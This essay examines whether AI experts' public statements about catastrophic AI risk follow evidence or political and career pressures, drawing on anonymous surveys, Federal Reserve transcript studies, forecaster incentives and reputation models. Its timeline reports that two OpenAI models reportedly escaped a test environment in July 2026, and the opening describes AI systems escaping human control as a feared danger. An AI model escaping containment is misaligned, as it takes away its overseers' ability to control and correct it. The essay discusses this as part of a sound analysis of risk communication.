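# Do experts' public statements about AI risk follow the political climate or the evidence?

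## The question and what each answer predicts

AI researchers, the companies that employ many of them and government officials have argued in public for years about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The dangers they discuss range from people using AI to make biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control, and the worst case is human extinction. The argument centres on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Experts' statements about these dangers have changed a good deal since 2023, and signed statements also differ from anonymous ones.

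On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). A year later a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers, in an anonymous survey, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

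It is tempting to conclude that the field announces one thing and thinks another, but these two numbers can't show that. The signers volunteered, and nobody knows how many of them answered the survey. The questions differ too: a person can want governments to prioritise extinction risk and still worry most about misinformation. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about control or "alignment", meaning whether AI systems will do what people intend. (Larger, but still only 4%.)

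How much of the variation in what experts say about AI risk comes from new evidence, and how much from the political climate, their employers' interests or a change in who is speaking? A legislator who hears fewer warnings this year than last needs to know whether the danger has shrunk or experts now risk more by giving warnings.

### The terms

A public statement is anything an expert or organisation says under their own name, whether in a letter, an interview, testimony or a company filing. An anonymous answer is a reply to a survey or reporter that readers cannot trace to a named person. The political climate is what governments, parties and the public reward or punish people for saying at a given time.

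The economist Timur Kuran defines preference falsification as selecting, under social pressure, "a public preference that differs from one’s private preference" (*Private Truths, Public Lies*, 1995, quoted by Econlib). An engineer who privately fears extinction but tells a conference that such fears are science fiction is falsifying her preference. If she keeps quiet instead, she is censoring herself rather than falsifying, but the audience doesn't hear her concern in either case.

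*Audience effects* (Hamilton and Lind, 2016) defines an audience effect as a change in behaviour that comes from being watched, or from believing that one is. People give more to charity, for instance, when others can see the donation. In speech, an audience effect is a change in what a person says because of who will hear it. This need not involve any falsehood. A chief executive might stress AI's dangers when speaking to senators and its revenue when speaking to investors, and believe both claims.

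Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) that 66% to 80% of Americans support major climate policies, but Americans on average estimate that support at 37% to 43%. AI researchers also misjudge each other's views. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-technology researchers by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, respondents guessed that 47% of their peers thought scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but 17% did. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, people in seven of the eleven countries underestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly human-caused, while people in the other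 four overestimated it.

Selection of speakers means that the overall message changes because different people are speaking, while each person's views and words stay the same. In March 2026, some of the people attending a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* filled in a survey before it began. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment was 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A reporter who interviewed people at that event one year and at a trade fair the next could accurately report a sharp drop in concern among interviewees.

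### Four explanations

If experts' statements follow the evidence, they should talk more about danger when AI becomes more dangerous. The best support for this explanation comes from officials who had strong political reasons to play down the danger. For more than a year the Trump administration derided worries about AI safety. Then in spring 2026 it began to discuss reviewing new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had proved alarmingly good at finding ways to break into software. (The columnist discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic.) The Week's *AI* also cites Mythos but adds two other causes: other countries had begun to write their own rules, and David Sacks, the adviser most hostile to regulation, had lost his post.

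**Political climate.** Experts' beliefs may stay fairly steady while the consequences of voicing them change. In February 2025, Axios reported that Republicans had been open to safety as part of the AI debate until the new administration signalled otherwise. A month later, the US standards agency, NIST, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The rewards for speaking out can change just as sharply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares two "nearly identical" posts by researchers leaving frontier labs. One drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and the other drew more than 100 million in September 2026, after the public had turned against data centres. View counts only measure the public's attention, so this explanation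 also requires experts to notice what the public will listen to and adjust what they say.

**Interest.** Experts who run or work for AI companies have salaries, shares and careers at stake. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former lab employees wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Senate to require federal licences in 2023 but told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Either the company having more to lose from regulation or the change of government could explain this reversal equally well, so Altman's record alone cannot separate the effect of interest from that of the political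 climate.

**Selection of speakers.** The overall message can change without any expert lying or changing their mind if editors and committee chairs pick different speakers each year. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the public debate amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists, while the people who do the technical work go largely unheard. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says the public "moved on" from extinction after 2023, then introduces Nate Soares, a researcher who had not moved on and had since co-written the book at the centre of the Harvard event.

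Pressure from the political climate or an employer can push experts towards silence or towards alarm. As an example of silence, Soares reports in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that some members of Congress praised the forthcoming book privately, but none would yet endorse it. Sacks alleged that alarm is rewarded when he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win regulation in its own favour (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). A witness before Canada's Parliament called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt demonstrably false, because the concern is decades older than the companies (openparliament.ca). That is a good answer about where the belief came from, but it doesn't explain why a company voices the belief in one month and not another.

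People sometimes disagree about whether outside pressure encourages or discourages a particular statement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at "greater than 10 percent", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that observers saw the post as either a blunder or marketing.

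The same people will sound more worried anonymously than in public if they have an incentive to stay quiet, and less worried if they have an incentive to raise alarm. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that many employees no longer believed their labs' strongest models could be safely released. On the record, the companies' spokespeople pointed to new safety requirements and a willingness to slow down. This looks like an incentive to stay quiet, though people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff. Even in a public warning, a July 2026 statement by lab employees, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

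### What each explanation predicts

A public statement can be treated as the sum of the speaker's private belief, the influence of the political climate, and the influence of the speaker's own interests. Anonymity removes most of both influences, because nobody can reward or punish a person they can't identify. The overall public message is the average of these sums across whoever is speaking.

If evidence drives what experts say, their public statements and anonymous answers should shift in the same direction after a new capability or an incident, because both reflect what they believe. The shift should also appear across companies and among people whose interests favor the opposite view. Experts' beliefs do respond to such events. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how the participating experts saw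 AI progress.

A change in the political climate affects only the pressure on what experts say publicly. Their public statements should then shift abruptly at elections, executive orders and turns in the polls, while their anonymous answers stay the same. Even a small event may produce a large shift if many experts have been waiting for someone else to speak first.

If self-interest shapes experts' statements, then statements made on the same day, with the same evidence and under the same government, should differ by employer. The same company should also talk about risk differently to investors than to legislators, and researchers who change jobs should change their tone soon afterwards.

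Detecting selection requires following individuals. If each person's statements in 2025 match their statements in 2023 but the average level of concern has still fallen, different people are speaking. Selection is also hard to separate from the political climate, because an election replaces the officials who speak for a government, even though each official's view may have stayed the same.

### A simple comparison

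The predictions about evidence and climate lead to a piece of arithmetic. Let P be the share of experts' public statements that describe AI as a possible cause of extinction, and A the share of anonymous answers that do. Over some period, take

D = (change in P) − (change in A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P falls from 60% to 35% while A rises from 40% to 45%. The change in P is −25 percentage points and the change in A is +5, so D is −25 − 5 = −30. The experts' anonymous answers became slightly more worried, though someone who followed only their public statements would think they had calmed down. Something other than belief lowered P by 30 points relative to A. D doesn't show what it was, because climate, interest and selection all affect D. Separating them takes the further checks by employer, audience and individual.

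Using changes also avoids part of the problem with the petition and the survey of 2023 and 2024. If public speakers are always more alarmed than survey respondents, or one question always draws more agreement than the other, the constant difference cancels out, provided both measures keep their meaning. The meaning of a word count can change. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted words on OpenAI's website and found that the vocabulary of safety rose five-fold in 2023–2024. By mid-2025, however, the typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing", which a count of the word "safety" would treat the same as a warning.

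A harder problem is that anonymous respondents live in the same political climate as everyone else. Suppose a third of the climate's pressure leaks into their answers, through habit or because they doubt the promise of anonymity, and that climate is the only source of pressure. The same invented figures then imply a pressure of −45 points and a 20-point rise in private worry. The public change is 20 − 45 = −25, and the anonymous change is 20 − 15 = +5. Leakage therefore makes D understate the pressure, and in this example the anonymous answers show only 5 points of the 20-point rise in worry.

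The political climate may also change what people believe. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the Harvard event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Newcomers changed their estimates most, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and a fifth lowered them. This is mildly reassuring about surveys of specialists, though the audience was self-selected. Where persuasion works, public and anonymous answers rise together and D stays near zero, as would happen with new evidence.

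Evidence can also change the political climate. If a frightening new model raises private worry by 10 points and, by making worry respectable, adds another 20 points to public statements, D is +20. That seems to point to politics, even though the model caused both changes. This makes spring 2026 hard to interpret, because Mythos, Sacks's departure and the turn in opinion on data centres came within a few months of each other.

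Early 2025 offers a cleaner test because the political turn followed an election, not an AI incident. The test is not perfectly clean, since Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists growing competition over AI among the possible reasons for the turn, alongside the change of governments. Tech Brew (2025) and Goldman's *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (2025) record other steps in that year's turn.

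| Date | Political climate | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders labs to share safety tests | |
| November 2023 | UK hosts the "AI Safety Summit" | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 | OpenAI releases o1, its first "reasoning" model |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US election | |
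| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance derides "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris | |
| February 2025 | UK's AI Safety Institute swaps "Safety" for "Security" | |
| March 2025 | NIST tells partner scientists to drop "AI safety" | |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute loses "Safety" from its name | |
| July 2025 | Trump signs an AI order at the "Winning the AI Race" summit | |
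| October 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering | |
| February–March 2026 | Public opinion turns against data centres | |
| March 2026 | Sacks leaves his post as AI adviser | |
| Spring 2026 | White House discusses reviewing models before release | Mythos shows advanced hacking ability |
| July 2026 | | Two OpenAI models reportedly escape a test environment |
| September 2026 | Senators of both parties take up extinction risk | |
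| November 2026 | | An unreleased Claude model proves the Riemann hypothesis |

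## How experts in other fields speak when an audience is added

Nobody recorded what AI researchers told each other before and after the political turn of early 2025, so nobody can check directly whether they became more guarded. Economists can check this for the officials who set US interest rates, because in 1993 those officials learned that their staff had kept transcripts of their closed meetings for years and that outsiders would read them.

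### The Federal Reserve transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, or Fed, the US central bank. Its 19 members are seven governors, who work together in Washington, and the presidents of twelve regional Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at a time. Under Alan Greenspan, who became chairman in 1987, members first took turns describing the economy. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others said whether they agreed, and the committee voted.

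Federal Reserve staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then wiped the tapes. Staff did reuse them, but kept a nearly word-for-word typescript. Most of the committee learned about this archive in October 1993, after a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy pressed the matter (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

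Before November 1993, members thought only their colleagues would ever know what they said. Afterwards, they assumed anyone could read their words five years later. The change came from outside and surprised nearly everyone, and many of the same people served before and after it.

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposed rate. According to the corrected figures in *The FOMC* (Meade 2005), voting members voiced disagreement 11.8% of the time but officially dissented only 7.5% of the time. The Fed published the votes all along, so some members were already arguing against a proposal in private and supporting it in public. Members without a vote that year disagreed more often, 19.3% of the time. Meade notes that a member might reasonably think a small disagreement isn't worth a formal dissent.

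Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to ask whether publication made members less willing to disagree aloud. They found that it did. In their summary for VoxEU, they add that the result holds after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. The size of the drop is easiest to see in the counts that Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, made from Meade's data. They compared 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it, counting only voting members. (The figures for Reserve Bank presidents are the totals minus the governors.)

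| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| – by Reserve Bank presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| – by Reserve Bank presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Voiced dissent fell from about 15% of opinions to about 8%. Decisions in the later period do not appear to have been easier, since the Fed changed its interest rate ten times then and five times in the earlier period. But the transcripts may not explain the whole decline. Dissenting votes, which were public throughout, fell even more steeply. Greenspan's growing authority could have reduced both kinds of dissent.

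Members may also have moved their arguments elsewhere. Swank and colleagues think that governors began settling their differences informally before the official meeting, which would explain why the drop was so much larger among them than among the presidents, who worked in other cities. Greenspan had predicted this shift. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the board's discussion the day before a committee meeting was "a much truer give-and-take" than the meeting itself. If this explanation is right, the transcripts would show officials agreeing more when they had only stopped disagreeing on the record. The governors stayed united in public, casting just 4 of the committee's 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013 (Calomiris 2020).

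Before-and-after comparisons like these can mislead when something else was already changing. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) found that the share of sentences containing the language of reasoning rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after it. The rise began when Greenspan arrived in 1987, before publication, so openness may not have caused it.

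Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans. Influences such as a recession or a change in how staff edited the transcripts should affect both groups, but publicity should matter more to newcomers, because outsiders haven't yet made up their minds about them. The economists used software that sorts words into topics, then measured how each member's contributions changed after 1993 relative to those of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

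In the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% relative to veterans', and they brought up a wider range of topics, apparently because they had prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, where members have to respond to the chairman on the spot, newcomers made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions, again relative to veterans. They also kept to a narrower set of topics.

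The evidence that newcomers became less willing to disagree is weaker than the evidence that they withdrew from the argument. Their estimated chance of going along with Greenspan rose by only 3.5% relative to veterans', and the committee's average didn't change significantly. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded dissents instead of the software's estimate, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant.

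Even so, publicity seems to have made newcomers more useful. After 1993 the topics they raised better predicted what the rest of the committee, and Greenspan in particular, would talk about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved. An expert's public statement can therefore be both better researched and less candid than a private remark.

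### Forecasters who profit from attention

The Fed's newcomers played safe, but an audience can also reward people for standing out. *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) studies economists who publish predictions of economic growth. Some of their customers track each forecaster's accuracy closely. Others use forecasts only occasionally and go to whoever did best last time. To win the occasional customers, a forecaster has to be right when most rivals are wrong.

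Suppose ten forecasters all believe that growth will be 2% with probability 0.6 and 4% with probability 0.4, and that those who are right split 100 units of publicity equally. If all ten predict 2%, each can expect 0.6 × 100 ÷ 10 = 6 units. One who switches to 4% can expect 0.4 × 100 = 40. Others will follow until six predict 2% and four predict 4%. Each forecaster can then expect 10 units, and nobody gains by switching. A newspaper would report that economists are divided, although all ten believe the same thing.

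Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 20 years of predictions from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects named forecasts. In the 1997 version of the study, the average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters strayed far from it year after year. How far they strayed depended on their industry, and those whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest.

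People can also exaggerate when they have no customers to impress. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, a later study, found that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much when news arrives, and that people who don't call themselves professionals do it too. Over-revising differs from straying from the average, but it is a reason to doubt that strategy explains every bold forecast. The differences between industries are still harder to explain without strategy.

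### Climate scientists and caution

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists, though often accused of exaggerating, have tended towards understatement, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists' professional values, such as restraint and moderation, make them wary of alarming conclusions even when the evidence supports them.

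*Climate change prediction* cites reviews showing that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, under-predicted some important features of global warming. The Canadian site Pieuvre describes two such reviews. One, from 2008, found that sea levels had risen more than two of the three previous IPCC reports had predicted. The other, a 2009 synthesis of hundreds of studies, found that scientists had underestimated what would happen on several subjects and overestimated it on none.

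RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argues instead that the examples reveal a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe. If a model can't yet represent how an ice sheet breaks up, its sea-level forecast will be too low, however brave its makers are. It also points out that one of the examples, a 1992 prediction of Arctic ozone depletion, turned out to be wrong.

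This objection is hard to answer with the evidence in the paper. The Fed studies compare what people said in front of different audiences, while the climate reviews compare what scientists said with what later happened. A low forecast could come from fear of looking alarmist or from an honest mistake. To tell which, someone would need to know what the same scientists privately expected at the time.

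### How honest advice loses information

Fear of looking alarmist could still distort advice, even from an expert who wants only to help. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, uses a mathematical model to show how. In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and both want the same outcome. But the decision-maker suspects that the adviser might be someone who always pushes for a particular decision.

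In a simplified, invented example, a hundred engineers each advise a mayor on whether a bridge needs repair, and half the bridges are damaged. Twenty of the engineers are biased, perhaps because they own shares in a construction firm, and recommend repair whatever they find. The other 80 are honest. The mayors can't tell which engineers are biased, and they never learn the true condition of their bridges.

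1. Suppose first that every honest engineer tells the truth. Forty of them find damage and recommend repair, along with all 20 biased engineers. A third of the 60 who recommend repair are therefore biased, so an honest engineer who reports damage sees the mayor's suspicion of her rise from 20% to 33%. Had she called the bridge sound, it would have fallen to zero.

2. She cares about this because she wants the mayor to listen to her next year, when a more important bridge may be at stake. So she has a reason to call this one sound.

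3. If half of the honest engineers who find damage do this, only 40 engineers recommend repair, and half of them are biased. Honesty has become more expensive for those who still practise it. A mayor who hears that a bridge is sound will now be wrong a third of the time.

4. If the remaining honest engineers give in as well, only the biased ones recommend repair, and they do so whether or not there is damage. The mayors now learn nothing from either answer.

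Morris proves the general result that an adviser who cares enough about her reputation conveys no information. Nobody in the example wants this outcome, since the honest engineers and the mayors all want to repair damaged bridges. The engineers stay quiet partly to protect their future influence.

Which way experts distort their advice depends on which bias the listener suspects. If the mayors worried about engineers who hide damage to save the city money, honest engineers would have a reason to recommend repairs that weren't needed. Unwelcome advice may also be insincere. Chen and Ishida, who extended the model, found that experts with long careers ahead of them may have reputational reasons to say the politically incorrect thing.

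The engineers' incentives would change if the mayors found out which bridges were damaged. Suppose that every honest engineer tells the truth and that inspectors later open up the 50 damaged bridges. All 50 engineers who advised on them recommended repair, and 10 of them (20%) were biased, the same share as at the start. An honest warning that an inspection has confirmed therefore no longer makes the engineer look more likely to be biased.

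### How large the gaps are among ordinary people

Experiments outside expert committees give a better idea of how much an audience typically changes what people say, because researchers can randomly assign who has an audience. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) asked students at the University of California, San Diego, for their views on sensitive political questions. For the first experiment, Braghieri planned to promise anonymity to one randomly chosen group and hint to the other that their answers might not stay private.

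The average gap between private and public answers was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). If students split evenly on a question in private and their views followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move agreement from 50% in private to between 54% and 58% in public. In *When Humans and Machines Don't Say What They Think*, a podcast on the study, Fradkin and Benzell (2025) call these differences surprisingly small. Benzell also objects that people adjust what they say in public almost by definition, and that how much they adjust depends heavily on the setting.

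The loss of information was larger. Public statements were 30% to 50% less informative than private ones, according to Orlando in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university. A small average shift can lose this much information if people shift by different amounts. If everyone moves five points in the same direction, a listener can subtract five points and recover what they think. But when only people with unpopular views move, their answers start to look like everyone else's, and the listener can't separate them by subtracting. Braghieri also found that listeners didn't fully allow for the pressure on speakers.

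The pressure also varies over time. Angeli and Lowe's *Virtue Signals* compared what academics tweeted about racial justice with what they did. Those who tweeted about it were more likely to favour minority students in an experiment and worked with more Black co-authors, so in normal times the tweets were a useful guide to how they behaved. In the aftermath of the murder of George Floyd in 2020, when many more people were tweeting about it, the tweets became almost completely uninformative.

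Researchers can also estimate how many people hide an opinion without identifying them. In a list experiment, they randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "a candidate gave me money for my vote". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of people must have counted the extra statement. If only 22% admit to it when asked directly, about 8% of people hide it.

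Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, gathered 30 years of list experiments. According to PoliSciData's summary, the gap between direct answers and list estimates was often under 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. The article's *Errata* give corrected averages by subject. People under-reported selling their votes by 8.4 points, while questions about attitudes towards gay people showed no gap distinguishable from zero. The largest of these gaps, 14.2 points, came from studies in authoritarian settings where researchers expected people to overstate their views, and where answering honestly is most obviously dangerous.

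List experiments have weaknesses of their own. Gelman (2014), a statistician, worries that the length of the list might affect the answers. They are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add noise. According to the *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if dishonesty biases the direct answers by more than 5.6 points. An average can also hide two groups that adjust their answers in opposite directions, as might happen if some AI researchers feel pressure to sound worried and others to sound calm.

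### What AI shares with these cases

Like the Fed's newcomers, many AI researchers are still building careers, and like economic forecasters, they can gain attention with a striking prediction. They also face the suspicion in Morris's model, whether they warn or reassure. Some observers took Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction for marketing, while a lab employee who reassures people may seem to be protecting the company's sales. An honest employee will shade her advice according to which suspicion she expects from her listeners.

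The penalties for speaking candidly differ, though. A student in Braghieri's experiment risked some embarrassment, and a Fed official's words stayed sealed for five years. A lab employee who posts a warning could face an angry manager the next day, and may own shares whose price depends on how the public reacts. The modest gaps among students and survey respondents are therefore a starting point for estimating how much to discount AI experts' public statements, and the gaps among AI experts could well be larger.

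Private views are also harder to observe in AI. The Fed's transcripts record many of the same people speaking with and without an audience, but the open letters and anonymous surveys about AI do not allow that comparison.

The biggest difference is that nobody can check the most serious AI warnings against a later outcome. Government statistics eventually show how fast the economy grew, so Laster and colleagues could tell that the average forecast beat nearly every forecaster. Tide gauges measure sea level, so climate scientists can argue about whether their predictions err on the side of least drama. Hubinger, however, estimated a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade. If the chance is exactly 10%, humanity survives the decade with probability 0.9, compared with 0.999 if a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% is right. Survival is only 1.11 times as likely on the sceptic's estimate,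 so it would be weak evidence against the warning, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

Shorter-range claims, such as when a model will pass a certain exam or whether one will break out of a test environment, are easier to test. Experts who make many of these predictions build up a record that others can check. A good record is evidence that an expert understands how AI is progressing, but it is weaker evidence that the expert is right about extinction, because a person can predict exam scores well and still be wrong about whether humans will keep control.

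## What AI researchers say in anonymous surveys, 2016 to 2026

Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys without having their names published. Their answers are the closest available evidence of what researchers say privately, which can be compared with the field's public letters and testimony. Interpreting the answers takes some care because the surveys reached different people and asked different questions.

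### The AI Impacts series

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. Katja Grace has led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues contact people who have published at leading AI research venues. In the first two waves, these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added four more venues and contacted about 20,000 researchers. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

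| Wave | Replies | Response rate | Median answers to questions about extinction or similar outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5%, 5%, 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% |

The 2024 results are missing from the published series. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated October 2025, Grace described them as "coming soon". A year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the estimates of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, still using 2023 figures for the humans. The series therefore predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

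About half of the 2023 respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter estimated the probability of this happening within the next 100 years. Another quarter estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. All respondents also divided 100% among possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

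The 1,321 researchers who got the plain version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* records. The two figures differ because a minority gave very high answers. Ten researchers who answered 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 60% would produce exactly this result: the two middle answers are both 5%, and the average is 162 ÷ 10 = 16.2%. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher in this group sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, that the average estimate is about one in six, or that four in ten put the chance at 10% or more. (In the real survey, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the question.)

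The median answer to the version about losing control was 10%, double the figure for the plain version. As a group, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No individual was inconsistent, since AI Impacts randomly assigned the two versions to different people. But mentioning a particular danger seems able to double the typical estimate, which is a good reason not to read much into a difference of 5% versus 10% between two surveys.

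Researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive moved much earlier between the last two published waves, which were only fourteen months apart. In 2022, they expected a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, they expected the same chance by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. These dates also depend heavily on wording, since the 2023 answers to two questions that describe nearly the same thing are almost seventy years apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, and a large shift in anonymous forecasts soon afterwards is what one would expect if researchers were responding to evidence.

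Yet the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Perhaps researchers came to expect the same danger sooner. Their estimates may also have changed without moving the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many choose 5%. If one of the ten invented researchers moves from 1% to 5% and the one who answered 10% moves to 40%, the mean rises from 16.2% to 19.6% and the median stays the same. Other answers did change. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then barely moved in 2023.

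### Why few researchers worry most about extinction

The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw a 5% chance of something like extinction, while only 3% of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both results can be accurate, because AI Impacts asked for a probability and the University College London (UCL) team asked for a single chief worry, so anyone who named misinformation could not also name extinction. If a thousand researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation because they could already see it happening, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and the UCL team would report that nobody worried most about extinction.

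Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were both optimistic and worried about AI. About 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. More than half of all respondents thought AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

Researchers could sincerely give a 5% estimate and still worry more about other problems, even though a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, whereas people asked about their worries may think of the next few years. Many respondents may also hold their 5% loosely, as a guess they made because they were asked. The ranking is therefore useful evidence of how much the probability matters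 to the people who gave it. It also contradicts any claim that most AI researchers regard extinction as the field's most pressing problem.

Low shares are also normal when people choose from a long list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a team at MIT recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Each picked the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and "dangerous capabilities" (21.6%). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 3 ÷ 24 = 12.5%, so even the top concern got only about twice the share expected by chance.

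The MIT experts also didn't always worry most about the risks they considered most severe. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own area but could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern.

### Safety specialists and everyone else

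Estimates are much higher in surveys of people who work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed people who were about to attend. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was 2033.

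People who believe the risk is high have a good reason to take up this kind of work, so we would expect this group to give high estimates. Some readers also objected that the organisers had circulated memos arguing for particular priorities, which could have influenced the answers. One of those involved replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Even if so, the survey covers a committed minority, and we can infer little from its 25% figure about what an ordinary AI researcher thinks.

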